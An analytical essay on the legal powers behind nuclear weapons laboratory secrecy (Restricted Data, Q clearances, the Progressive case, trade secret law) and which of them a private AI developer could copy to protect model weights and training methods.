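# The legal powers behind nuclear weapons laboratory secrecy, and which of them a private AI company could copy

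## How a weapons laboratory protects secrets, and what a company would have to copy

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three national laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, whose main sites are in Albuquerque and Livermore. The government has tried to keep their work from other countries since the 1940s, using legal powers that ordinary companies lack. Companies that develop advanced AI now hold secrets that foreign intelligence services have good reason to want, and some security researchers want those companies to be able to withstand these services. How well a company could do this depends partly on engineering and money, and partly on law. The subject here is which of the laboratories' legal powers a private AI developer could reproduce, and how.

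### The laboratories and their five powers

The federal government owns the laboratories and hires companies or university bodies, called management and operating contractors, to run them. The government acts through the Department of Energy (DOE) and, within it, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons. NNSA's *Locations* page lists the operators as Triad National Security at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore National Security at Livermore, and National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia at Sandia. The contracts are long and very large. NNSA recently extended the Sandia contract, held by a Honeywell subsidiary, by up to ten years, and Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years* puts the extension's possible value at about $63.55 billion. NNSA also keeps a field office for each laboratory, with its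 own physical security and cybersecurity specialists, to check that the contractor does what it promised.

Private companies already do the daily work of guarding nuclear secrets, but they do it on government property and are backed by the government's powers.

Los Alamos and Livermore, the design laboratories, are responsible for the part of the weapon that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia develops the nonnuclear components and does the systems engineering. Since the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, the laboratories have come to rely on computer simulation, along with experiments and inspections, to judge whether aging weapons would still work. Their classified supercomputers therefore hold simulation codes, the weapon designs that go into them, data from old tests, and the results. Public descriptions give little more detail than this. This July,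 *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reported plans for two more machines.

Five powers protect a weapons laboratory's secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons, producing special nuclear material, or using that material for energy is Restricted Data, which stays secret until the government declassifies it. DOE decides who may see it by granting or refusing clearances, and access to the most sensitive Restricted Data requires a Q clearance. Counterintelligence officers work to detect and counter spying by foreign intelligence services. Under criminal statutes, federal prosecutors can seek prison terms for people who disclose the secrets. Finally, the government owns the sites, so it sets the rules there and can post armed officers to enforce them.

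### What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

An AI developer's most obvious secret is its model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, notes that training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model, which the report estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Those prices are old, but running a stolen model is still far cheaper than making one. A thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release.

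Training methods are a different kind of secret from model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the earlier one, calls them algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief can use stolen weights at once, but needs chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen method. Someone who has those can use the method in every later model.

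Model weights take up terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers and monitor what data leaves. But a valuable method may fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the core idea of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. This matters legally because a company can protect a method only by controlling what people say, even after they leave.

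A developer's secrets also include models it has not released. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, focuses mainly on a company close to fully automating its own AI research. It argues that at that stage, more of a model's value comes from internal research than from sales to customers. It also lists the model's outputs among the things to protect, since a rival can use them to train an imitation.

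RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and defines a security level for each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
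| SL4 | Leading state cyber units on standard operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, years | Up to $1 billion |

(An insider at SL3 has far less money than a syndicate but already has access.) No level guarantees security. The definitions say that systems at the lower levels "can likely" stop their attackers, and that a Security Level 5 (SL5) system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them.

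The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* page states that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the task force's co-lead, Thiergart (2025), guessed that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. That informal estimate is well over a year old.

It is also unclear how much of a company SL5 would affect. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on weights, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that the strictest rules would affect only small groups working directly on frontier models. That is plausible for weights but less so for methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, expect protecting methods to restrict daily work more broadly, because those secrets are in conversations and documents throughout the company.

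### Why a contract is not a public power

A company can imitate much of this on paper. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the government's construction rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. They replace "Classified Information" with "SL5-protected information," let the company's chief security officer accredit the facility, and substitute a five-tier private clearance for the government's. In their version, all staff sign a nondisclosure agreement. Those in higher tiers also agree to report foreign contacts, limit outside jobs and give notice of travel, and people with custody of the model weights accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

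What holds this structure up is contract, and a contract differs from a public power in five respects.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. An employer can require every employee, supplier and visitor to sign one, but it usually has no contract with a journalist, a competitor or a foreign agent. A statute applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they have signed anything.

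An employment agreement gives a company only civil remedies. The company can dismiss an employee and sue for money or for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The agreement cannot impose a prison term, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that punishes a breach with a ruinous fine instead of estimating the loss. The threat of damages may deter a salaried engineer, but it will not deter an intelligence service with a billion dollars for the operation.

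The private copy is probably weakest at gathering information. A company can log what happens on its own systems, ask applicants questions, and check their answers against records open to it. Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Private SF-86," named after the long questionnaire that applicants for a government clearance fill in, but the company would have to verify the answers from sources that a private party may lawfully use. If an intelligence agency knows that an applicant's old friend recruits for a foreign service, the company has no right to find out. The company can demand documents and testimony once it files a lawsuit, but the secret has usually leaked by then.

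The law reserves most use of force for the government. Private guards can turn people away, remove trespassers, defend themselves and, under rules that vary by state, briefly detain someone they catch in a crime. They cannot obtain a search warrant or a wiretap. RAND's catalogs of ways to steal AI secrets include an armed break-in and a military takeover, which no company security department can plan to defeat by itself.

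Employment law restricts private employers more than it restricts the government. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff but exempts government employers. Federal immigration law bars a company from choosing to hire only citizens and turning away refugees and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Few AI developers would want such a rule anyway, since nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China, according to a count cited by AI Frontiers. California, home to much of the industry, voids almost all agreements not to compete, so an employee who guarded a model's weights can generally join a rival the next week, taking what she knows with her, though she must still keep it secret.

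For each power, these limits depend on whether the company acts on its own or under a government contract. The citizenship rule, for example, has an exception for government contracts, so a hiring policy that would be unlawful as the company's own choice is lawful when an agency properly imposes it as a contract term.

### Five routes to the same effect

- The company's own contracts, with staff, suppliers, landlords and customers. These need no official's permission and can start at once.
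- Agreement with the government. The company might take on classified work and obtain a facility clearance, the government's determination that a company may hold or use classified information. Or an agency might agree to share warnings about spies. Both sides must consent, and the agency can give only what existing law lets it give.
- Designation under existing law, a government act that places a named company, item or kind of information under a legal control regime. Export controls are the familiar example. A company can ask for designation but cannot perform it, and the government may act over its objection.
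- A new statute. Congress could, say, make certain model weights secret by law, as it did with weapons information in 1946, within whatever limits the Constitution sets.
- Government ownership. The government would buy or build the facilities and hold the models, and the company would at most stay on as operator, in the position that Triad has at Los Alamos.

The order runs roughly from the least a company gives up to the most. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may be inadequate against the attackers they have in mind, and suggest classified contracts, information sharing and new statutory authority as possible remedies. In the terms above, these require either agreement with the government or a new statute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think that a company may not be able to implement some measures at the top two levels without government help.

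### An engineer, a stranger and a file

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer in San Francisco has signed a confidentiality agreement. She sends a file describing a new training method to a man she met at a conference. He has never dealt with the company.

The company has a strong case against the engineer. She broke her agreement, so it can dismiss her, sue for its loss, and ask a court to order her to return every copy and keep silent. It can also sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The company must prove both the value and the reasonable steps, and the steps are in doubt if half the staff could open the file. If the company wins, the court can award it its losses and her gains, plus up to twice that sum if she acted willfully and maliciously.

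The company's remedies have limits. It forfeits the extra award and its lawyers' fees if it never gave her the notice that the Act requires. That notice tells employees that they may disclose secrets in confidence to officials or to a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The court may not bar her from another job merely because of what she knows. If the method was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, she cannot pay damages that would cover the loss.

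The stranger is harder to sue because he signed nothing, so the company has no contract claim against him. But Congress has given trade secret owners a right to sue people they never dealt with, depending on what those people knew. If he paid the engineer for the file, or had reason to know that she owed her employer secrecy, the company can sue him for taking it and for using it. If she passed it off as a hobby project and he reasonably believed her, he has done nothing wrong yet. The company should then write to him immediately, because once he knows the truth, further use or disclosure can make him liable. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order the file seized without warning him, and a law enforcement officer, not the company, carries out the order.

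Speed also matters because a method that becomes generally known stops being a trade secret. If that happens because he posted the file online before the letter arrived, the company has no claim against the people who read the method there and use it.

Suppose instead that he works for a foreign intelligence service and flew home the next morning. The Act can apply to conduct abroad if a step that furthered the theft took place in the United States, as the engineer's did. The company could try to sue him, and might win if he never answered the suit, but it would probably never collect any money or recover the file. It can report him and the engineer to the FBI, but the government decides whether to investigate, arrest or charge them.

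## Restricted Data: information made secret by statute

The Atomic Energy Act applies more broadly than contracts or trade secret law. It can forbid a person to publish a fact about nuclear weapons design that she worked out herself, even if she has never worked for the government, signed an agreement or seen a classified document.

### The definition, clause by clause

Congress defined Restricted Data in section 2014(y) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. The definition begins "all data concerning" and names three subjects. It sets no test of importance or harm, and it does not depend on who produced the data or paid for the work.

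The weapons clause covers the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons." Under the Act, an atomic weapon is a device that uses atomic energy and serves mainly as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. This includes hydrogen bombs but not a missile that carries a warhead, as long as the two are separable. The original Act of 1946 listed only manufacture and utilization, and Congress added design when it replaced that Act in 1954, according to Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory history.

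The materials clause covers "the production of special nuclear material," chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Bombs require a much higher share than power stations do, but the same technology can enrich uranium for both, and the clause does not distinguish between the two uses.

The energy clause covers "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy," which means reactors. Read literally, it would make information about the core of a civilian power station secret. The government has since declassified most civilian reactor technology, so the clause now restricts less than its wording suggests.

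The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category, and everything else within the three subjects is secret by default.

Congress first considered a narrower category, according to *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have let basic scientific findings circulate and restricted only "related technical information," meaning the processes for using them. Over the following months, his committee learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and came to doubt that the Espionage Act would protect technical secrets. It also had trouble saying where science stopped and technique began. The committee eventually put both into one category.

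### How information leaves the category

Section 2162 of the U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare* provides for declassifying Restricted Data. The text still refers to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons program until 1975, but DOE now holds the authority. DOE must determine from time to time which data it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security," and must then declassify them. The 1946 test was harder to meet, since the AEC had to find that publication would not adversely affect the common defense at all. By switching to "undue" risk, Congress let officials weigh some danger against the benefits of openness.

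DOE and the Department of Defense can agree to move data that relate mainly to the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, the data are still secret, but military personnel can see them with their ordinary military clearances. Since 2013 the two departments have also been able to move weapons design information back into the stricter Restricted Data category.

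The government can declassify a whole topic as well as a single document. New findings in a declassified topic are normally unclassified from the start, but DOE's 1998 regulations allowed its officials to treat such a finding as Restricted Data if it had not spread widely.

When the AEC took over the wartime bomb project in January 1947, it inherited hundreds of thousands of documents, all secret until somebody reviewed them. More than a year passed before it released a substantial number of them.

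### Why people call it "born secret"

Officials call Restricted Data "born classified," and others say "born secret," because it is classified without anyone having to decide that it should be. Quist concludes that officials cannot make information Restricted Data, because the Act's definition already does that. They can only remove information from the category. The Act forbids passing Restricted Data to unauthorized people, but it does not forbid discovering it. A physicist without a clearance could therefore, in principle, write a document that she had no right to keep.

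DOE has treated private discoveries more cautiously than this theory requires. Under its 1998 regulations, information generated by private persons counted as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally decided so in writing.

### National security information and the government link

Officials classify most American secrets as national security information under an executive order, rather than as Restricted Data. President Obama signed that order, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis published that September, still treated it as the governing order.

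Under that order, information becomes secret only when an official with classification authority decides to classify it. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause, and the information must fall within one of the order's listed subjects. Above all, the government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had someone produce it. An earlier order, which President Carter issued in 1978, explicitly barred agencies from classifying the product of nongovernment research that used no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in that product.

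If an AI developer trains a model with its own money, on data it gathered itself, no official can classify the weights under the order merely because they are dangerous or valuable. If the Defense Department pays the same company to build a version for military planning, officials can classify that version because it was produced for the government. A company can therefore get this kind of secrecy only by agreement, and only for work in which the government has an interest.

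### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

The government has usually enforced the Act against private parties by asking them to comply. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, and they stopped. Quist knew of only one dispute over Restricted Data in which the government had to sue a private party.

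That dispute began in February 1979, when Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. Morland had interviewed scientists and officials and read public sources, and the government never claimed that he had used stolen documents. DOE received a copy for fact-checking. Its lawyers told the editors that parts of the article were Restricted Data and suggested that it could be published with cuts and rewriting, but the editors decided to print the whole article.

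The Justice Department obtained a temporary order against publication from the federal district court in Wisconsin on March 9. On March 26, after a closed hearing, Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which barred publication until a trial. This was a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech before publication. The Supreme Court presumes such orders to be unconstitutional, and in the Pentagon Papers case in 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War.

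Warren ruled differently for several reasons. The Act punishes anyone who "communicates, transmits or discloses" Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and he read those verbs to include printing an article. The magazine argued that the material was already public. Warren accepted that some of it was, but he said the article contained concepts "vital to the operation of the hydrogen bomb" that he could not find in the public realm. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in selecting and combining the relevant pieces. He thought the Pentagon Papers case was different because those papers were history and because Congress had passed a specific statute that applied to *The Progressive*'s case. Finally, he weighed the damage to a cherished right if he wrongly silenced the magazine against the chance that he might help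 bring about a nuclear war if he wrongly let it publish.

He found the statute neither vague nor overbroad. His opinion did not discuss the born-secret doctrine by name, but the House Committee on Government Operations thought this finding could count as tacit acceptance of it.

No higher court ruled on this reasoning. The Supreme Court declined to order a faster appeal, and the court of appeals heard argument on September 13. By then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, had sent newspapers and members of Congress a letter containing substantially the same information. The government got a court order against a student paper in Berkeley that seemed about to print it. The next day the *Madison Press Connection* published the letter, and on September 17 the government abandoned the case. In a settlement a year later, it agreed not to prosecute anyone.

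The case produced only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which does not bind other courts, and it concerned a subject where the harm was extremely easy to imagine. The injunction also did not keep the secret for long, because a second amateur worked it out within six months.

### Fusion pellets, laser enrichment and a regulation that never appeared

Morland described something the government already knew and kept secret. Whether the Act also covers a private company's new invention is a harder question, which the government's own lawyers worried about for decades.

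The Attorney General told the AEC in 1947 that Congress had probably meant Restricted Data to include private work, but suggested amending the Act to make this clear, perhaps by adding "whatever the source or origin." Congress never made the change. Through the 1950s the AEC avoided the problem by writing its secrecy rules into the contracts of companies that wanted access to its data. Then private firms took up centrifuge research, and some of them might not need the AEC's data. In 1964 the AEC's staff drafted a regulation, known as Part 26, that would require anyone who generated Restricted Data privately to get a permit before sharing it. A Justice Department lawyer replied in 1965 that the department was not fully satisfied that the Act covered such data. The New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee pointed out that Congress had never clearly faced the question, since important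 private research began only after 1954. The AEC redrafted Part 26 several times but never put it into force.

The next test of the Restricted Data statute came in late 1969, when KMS Industries, a Michigan research group, consulted the AEC about using short, powerful laser pulses to produce controlled fusion. The same physics could help someone design a hydrogen bomb. Although the AEC had the strongest secrecy statute in the country, it preferred to handle such cases through signed agreements it called no-fund contracts. No money changed hands, but the contracts gave the government a legal basis for controlling what the company disclosed.

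The clearest later example is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a laser process for enriching uranium developed by the Australian company Silex Systems. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that certain privately generated information about the process was Restricted Data. According to Quist, this was the first time a Secretary had used the 1998 procedure.

Secrecy News, a Federation of American Scientists publication, described the SILEX decision as unique but later issued a correction after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the director of DOE's classification office, told it of at least one other case. That case involved a technology like AVLIS, which uses lasers to separate isotopes in uranium vapor. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that officials had also considered some of the laser fusion work at KMS classified. Both accounts are officials' recollections,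 and there are no public details that would let an outsider check the AVLIS-like case. The KMS episode is better documented, because the House Committee on Government Operations drew on a study by DOE's historian. Weston-Dawkes also pointed to a 1972 notice in which the AEC told "any person" working on isotope separation to report once a process had worked, so that it could advise on classification.

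All these technologies involve either making bomb material or the physics of a bomb. Few firms worked on them, and most needed the government as a customer, licensor or supplier. That made it easier for officials to find the firms and get them to agree.

### What critics told Congress

In its 1980 report, the House committee reserved judgment on Restricted Data while it waited for papers released in the *Progressive* settlement. The report is often cited against the born-secret doctrine, but the criticism in its discussion of Restricted Data comes from witnesses and panels, some of them from the 1950s.

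Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, told Congress in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free" unless they concerned weapons or the AEC found a positive reason to keep them secret. In 1957 Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, complained that nobody outside the declassification office knew for certain what had been released, so outsiders dared to publish only stale material. V. Lawrence Parsegian, an engineering professor, said only a favored few could have new ideas about reactors, because only they knew what the problems were. After the *Progressive* case, the press lawyer Floyd Abrams argued that a secret, once public, could not be "rebottled," and that a law that depended on doing so could not work.

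DOE replied in June 1980 that the doctrine was as vital as it had been after the war, because more countries and even terrorist groups might now build a bomb. That argument works for weapons design. Earlier critics such as Ruebhausen and Parsegian, like a 1956 advisory panel, would have kept strict secrecy for weapons, but they objected to extending it to reactors, which had many peaceful uses and a growing industry. In these respects, AI training methods are much more like reactors than bombs.

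The committee did reach its own conclusions about a related law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under that Act, a defense agency can have the Patent Office keep an application secret, even one from a private inventor who has never dealt with the government. The committee found the system heavily weighted against such inventors. No court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and inventors had filed only 29 administrative claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945. But the Act applies only to people who apply for a patent, so it doesn't reach an AI developer that keeps its methods as trade secrets.

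### A student rediscovers a training method

Suppose an AI developer finds a way to train a model with half the usual computing power and tells only thirty employees. A doctoral student in Ohio who knows none of them then reaches the same method through her own experiments and posts a paper on it.

The company has no claim against her. The Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly excludes independent derivation from the improper means of getting a secret. The Supreme Court also noted in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) that trade secret law gives no protection against independent invention. If the company suspects a leak, it can sue and demand her notebooks and messages. But it has to prove that she got the method from someone inside, and her dated experiments will probably defeat the case.

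Her paper also ends the secret for everyone else, as a leak posted online would. The company keeps only the head start it had before she published.

Under a rule like the one for Restricted Data, her method would have been secret from the day she derived it, even though she had done all the work herself. She could ask officials to release it, but if she tried to publish without permission, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop her. Prosecutors might also charge her if she had the required intent or had reason to believe that disclosure would injure the country.

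But people would struggle to know what the rule covers, because a secret method can't appear on a public list for them to check. *The Progressive* made a similar complaint about the Atomic Energy Act, arguing that ordinary people could not tell Restricted Data from information the government had released. The complaint is weaker for bomb designs, because most people who work on them know the subject is sensitive. A student trying to make a language model cheaper to train would have much less warning.

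The company might dislike the rule too. Trade secret law lets the owner use, license or reveal its secret as it pleases. Under a Restricted Data rule, the government would decide who could see the method, and the company's own engineers might need clearances to keep using their own invention. Customers abroad probably could not have it at all. The rule would protect the company against the student, but only the Attorney General could seek an injunction to enforce it.

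Neither law would do much if she lived in Toronto. Quist reads the Act as treating even foreign atomic information as Restricted Data, but an American judge cannot stop a Canadian journal from printing it.

### Whether the Act covers AI today

A training method for a general-purpose model does not concern any of the Act's three subjects. The model's weights do not fall under the Act merely because they are powerful or dangerous, and officials cannot extend the Act to either by analogy with nuclear weapons.

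The Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model's description of how to build a nuclear weapon may well be Restricted Data, even if the model assembled it from public sources. They rely on the *Progressive* case, where the danger lay in combining "concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." They also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper in 1976 from public information, and write that the government then classified his work. They reason that a model with an undergraduate's knowledge of physics may come close to doing the same.

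They also distinguish between kinds of release. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and filters the model's outputs, perhaps only those outputs could be Restricted Data. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the filters, so the weights, or the part that encodes the nuclear information, might be secret from the start.

This distinction makes practical sense but fits the statute poorly. Data are classed as Restricted Data because of their subject, regardless of who can access them. If weapon designs are stored in the weights in a form that counts as data, they are Restricted Data even on a locked server, and the company's uncleared engineers already have access to them. It is also unclear what counts as data. A physicist who could derive a secret design, but has not done so, holds no Restricted Data. A model that could work one out given enough time might be in the same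 position, but no court has decided this.

Liability would also depend on the developer's state of mind. Zhang and Henderson think that a developer might have trouble denying that it had reason to expect harm, since AI companies have publicly warned that their models could give dangerous help with nuclear and other weapons. They note that once Judge Warren found the article harmful, he seemed to assume that the publisher had reason to expect the harm. They think a court would very likely find a violation if a model produced such instructions. That seems too confident, because the only authority is a preliminary ruling that no higher court reviewed, and it concerned a magazine whose editors knew what they were about to print.

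Even if the Atomic Energy Act covers weapons information inside a model, it would not protect anything else the developer wants to keep secret. A company could also avoid the Act's coverage by removing that information from the training data, if the removal worked. The clearest case for coverage is a model that a weapons laboratory trains on its own classified designs. Its weights could well contain Restricted Data, but that data would come from the designs, not the training method.

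### What a similar statute for AI would face

Mark and Scher consider whether Congress could make AI research secret by statute, as it did with atomic energy information. They are sympathetic to the idea but think the First Amendment would treat the parts of an AI system differently.

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect algorithms, the human-written procedures for training and running a model, as speech. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of State*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government demanded that he first get an arms export license. A district court held that his source code, the version people read and write, was speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit agreed that Bernstein's code deserved protection, but Mark and Scher read its opinion as denying that protection to object code, the version that only instructs a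 machine. They group model weights with object code because engineers do not discuss the trillions of numbers individually or use them to communicate with each other.

The line between methods and weights is plausible, but *Bernstein* is weak support for it. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Other courts have held that code can be both expressive and functional, and have upheld restrictions aimed at what it does. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can study them would argue that she is communicating too. Still, if Mark and Scher are right, Congress would have more room to control copies of weights than ideas about training. Control over weights would be less useful to a company than control over those ideas, because it can already guard its weights physically and an independent researcher is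 very unlikely to reproduce them exactly.

Classifying research would be harder to defend. A court order against publishing a paper is a classic prior restraint, and Mark and Scher expect the government to have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a phrase from the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979 the government could point to the destruction hydrogen bombs cause. In September 2025 they thought it had no comparable evidence for AI, though that could change. Even if everyone agreed that some future AI system might cause a catastrophe, the government would still have to connect that harm to the particular paper it wanted to block. Most papers on training describe modest improvements, which become dangerous, if ever, only after others have combined them with chips, data and further ideas.

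There are also reasonable arguments that courts would uphold such a statute. It would give judges the specific authorization from Congress that Warren found in the Atomic Energy Act but did not find in the Pentagon Papers case. Courts might also protect commercial research less than academic work. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher use that case mainly to defend a licensing system for releasing models, which they think would survive more easily than secrecy for research. Congress could also punish people after they publish instead of relying on injunctions. That would avoid the special rule against prior restraints, but the First Amendment restricts such punishment too.

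The objection is much weaker when the speaker has promised to keep quiet. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writings for review, even though the government conceded for the purposes of the case that his book contained no classified information. This is why both government and industry rely so heavily on employment contracts and access agreements. A new statute would add the most against people who made no such promise, like the student in Ohio, but its constitutional basis would be weakest in those cases.

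The President could not create such a category alone. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Mark and Scher found no existing statute that authorizes the classification of private AI research. They concluded that the Defense Production Act, which President Biden invoked for a since-revoked executive order on AI, exists to secure supplies for national defense and would not support secrecy for research. Export controls restrict sending some technology to foreign persons but generally do not cover published information.

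Congress would then have to write the definition. A definition modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, covering "all data concerning" the training of advanced models, would include textbooks, lecture notes and much of what ordinary software companies do. A list of particular methods would need to be secret, and it would go out of date as researchers found new ones. The senators of 1946 could start from work that the Army already held under guard, but Congress would have no such starting point for AI research. Mark and Scher note that the physical barriers to entry are also lower, so there would be many more people to watch.

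Congress has passed a narrower kind of secrecy law for private companies. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, wanted to protect the plants' plans for stopping thieves and saboteurs. It could not classify them under the executive order, because they had nothing to do with a government program. In 1980 Congress let it control this "Safeguards Information" without classifying it, if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to" cause significant harm by making theft or sabotage more likely. According to Quist, legislators rejected "could have" as too loose and "is likely to" as too strict. A similar law for AI could cover a developer's guard schedules, network defenses and plans for protecting its weights. It would be much easier to draft and defend than a ban on research, because it would not restrict what scientists may discover or publish,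 but it also would not keep a training method secret.

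## Q clearances and the vetting of staff

Nuclear weapons information is secret by statute, and DOE decides who may see it, one person at a time, through clearances such as the Q. An AI company makes a similar decision when it gives an engineer access to its model weights, but it has less information about her and must obey stricter employment law.

Suppose a computer scientist named Lin was born in Wuhan, came to California for her doctorate and became an American citizen eight years ago. Her parents are retired teachers in Wuhan, and her brother works there for a state-owned telecommunications company. She calls them every week. Livermore has offered her a job on weapons simulation codes, and an AI developer in San Francisco wants her to train its largest models.

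### Lin applies for a Q clearance

Under section 2165 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, Lin may not see Restricted Data until the government has investigated her "character, associations, and loyalty" and DOE has determined that her access will not endanger the common defense and security. DOE's contractors must agree to this in writing, so Livermore's operator cannot waive the rule for a recruit. If the investigation casts doubt on her loyalty, the FBI must conduct a full field investigation. A separate provision of the U.S. Code, *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities*, requires the same investigation for everyone at a weapons laboratory who works in or around a place where Restricted Data is present, including a plumber who never opens a classified file.

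Lin also has to be a US citizen. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, generally reserves clearances for citizens. An agency with a compelling reason can give a noncitizen expert limited access for a particular project, but the expert may see only what the United States could release to her own country, and investigators must be able to check the last ten years of her life. If Lin had remained a Chinese citizen, she would almost certainly have met neither condition.

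Lin then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which asks where she has lived, worked and studied, and about her relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, arrests and, within limits, her mental health. Lying on the form is a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. She may decline to answer a question, but DOE can then stop processing her case.

Investigators interview Lin, her references, and people who have worked with her or lived near her. They check police, court and credit records, and can search the government's own files, including those of the FBI and intelligence agencies. The Interior Business Center's *Three Tier Investigative Model* puts Q access in the highest tier of investigation, alongside Top Secret. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does most federal background investigations, reported in early 2025 that Top Secret cases were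 taking about eight months from start to finish. DOE makes its own decisions on Q clearances, so Lin's wait could be shorter or longer.

DOE judges the results under the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines, which cover thirteen subjects, including foreign influence, debt, alcohol and the mishandling of protected information. The eCFR's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016), the online text of Part 710 of DOE's regulations, describes the decision as "a comprehensive, common-sense judgment." Officials must weigh how serious any problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the person has changed. They resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. If nothing unfavorable turns up, Lin gets her clearance.

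The difficulty is her relatives abroad, who count against her if they create a heightened risk that a foreign government could pressure or exploit her. Officials can set that concern aside if the relatives' positions make a conflict of interest unlikely, or if her ties to the United States are so deep that they can expect her to resolve any conflict in its favor. It helps that her parents are retired, but her brother's employer doesn't help, and officials could reasonably decide either way.

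The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years. In 2020 it began replacing those reviews with continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs' *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Gets Visionary with New Vetting Doctrine* (2021). If DOE clears Lin, it can now review her background at any time. Under a directive in force since 2017, she must report foreign travel, any contact with someone she suspects of working for foreign intelligence, and continuing close relationships with foreign nationals. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024) also list a 1993 presidential directive on reporting foreign contacts. Some posts require a polygraph test.

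### The Human Reliability Program

People who handle nuclear explosives, or the quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium that the Department of Energy (DOE) guards most heavily, must join the Human Reliability Program (HRP) as well as hold a Q clearance. The program's rules appear in the eCFR's *Human Reliability Program* (2004). Nobody who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years can join. Every year a supervisor, medical staff, a manager and a security specialist review each participant. Participants take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year and must report worrying behavior in colleagues and in themselves. According to DOE's *What Is the HRP?*, their psychological evaluation includes a written or other formal test every third year.

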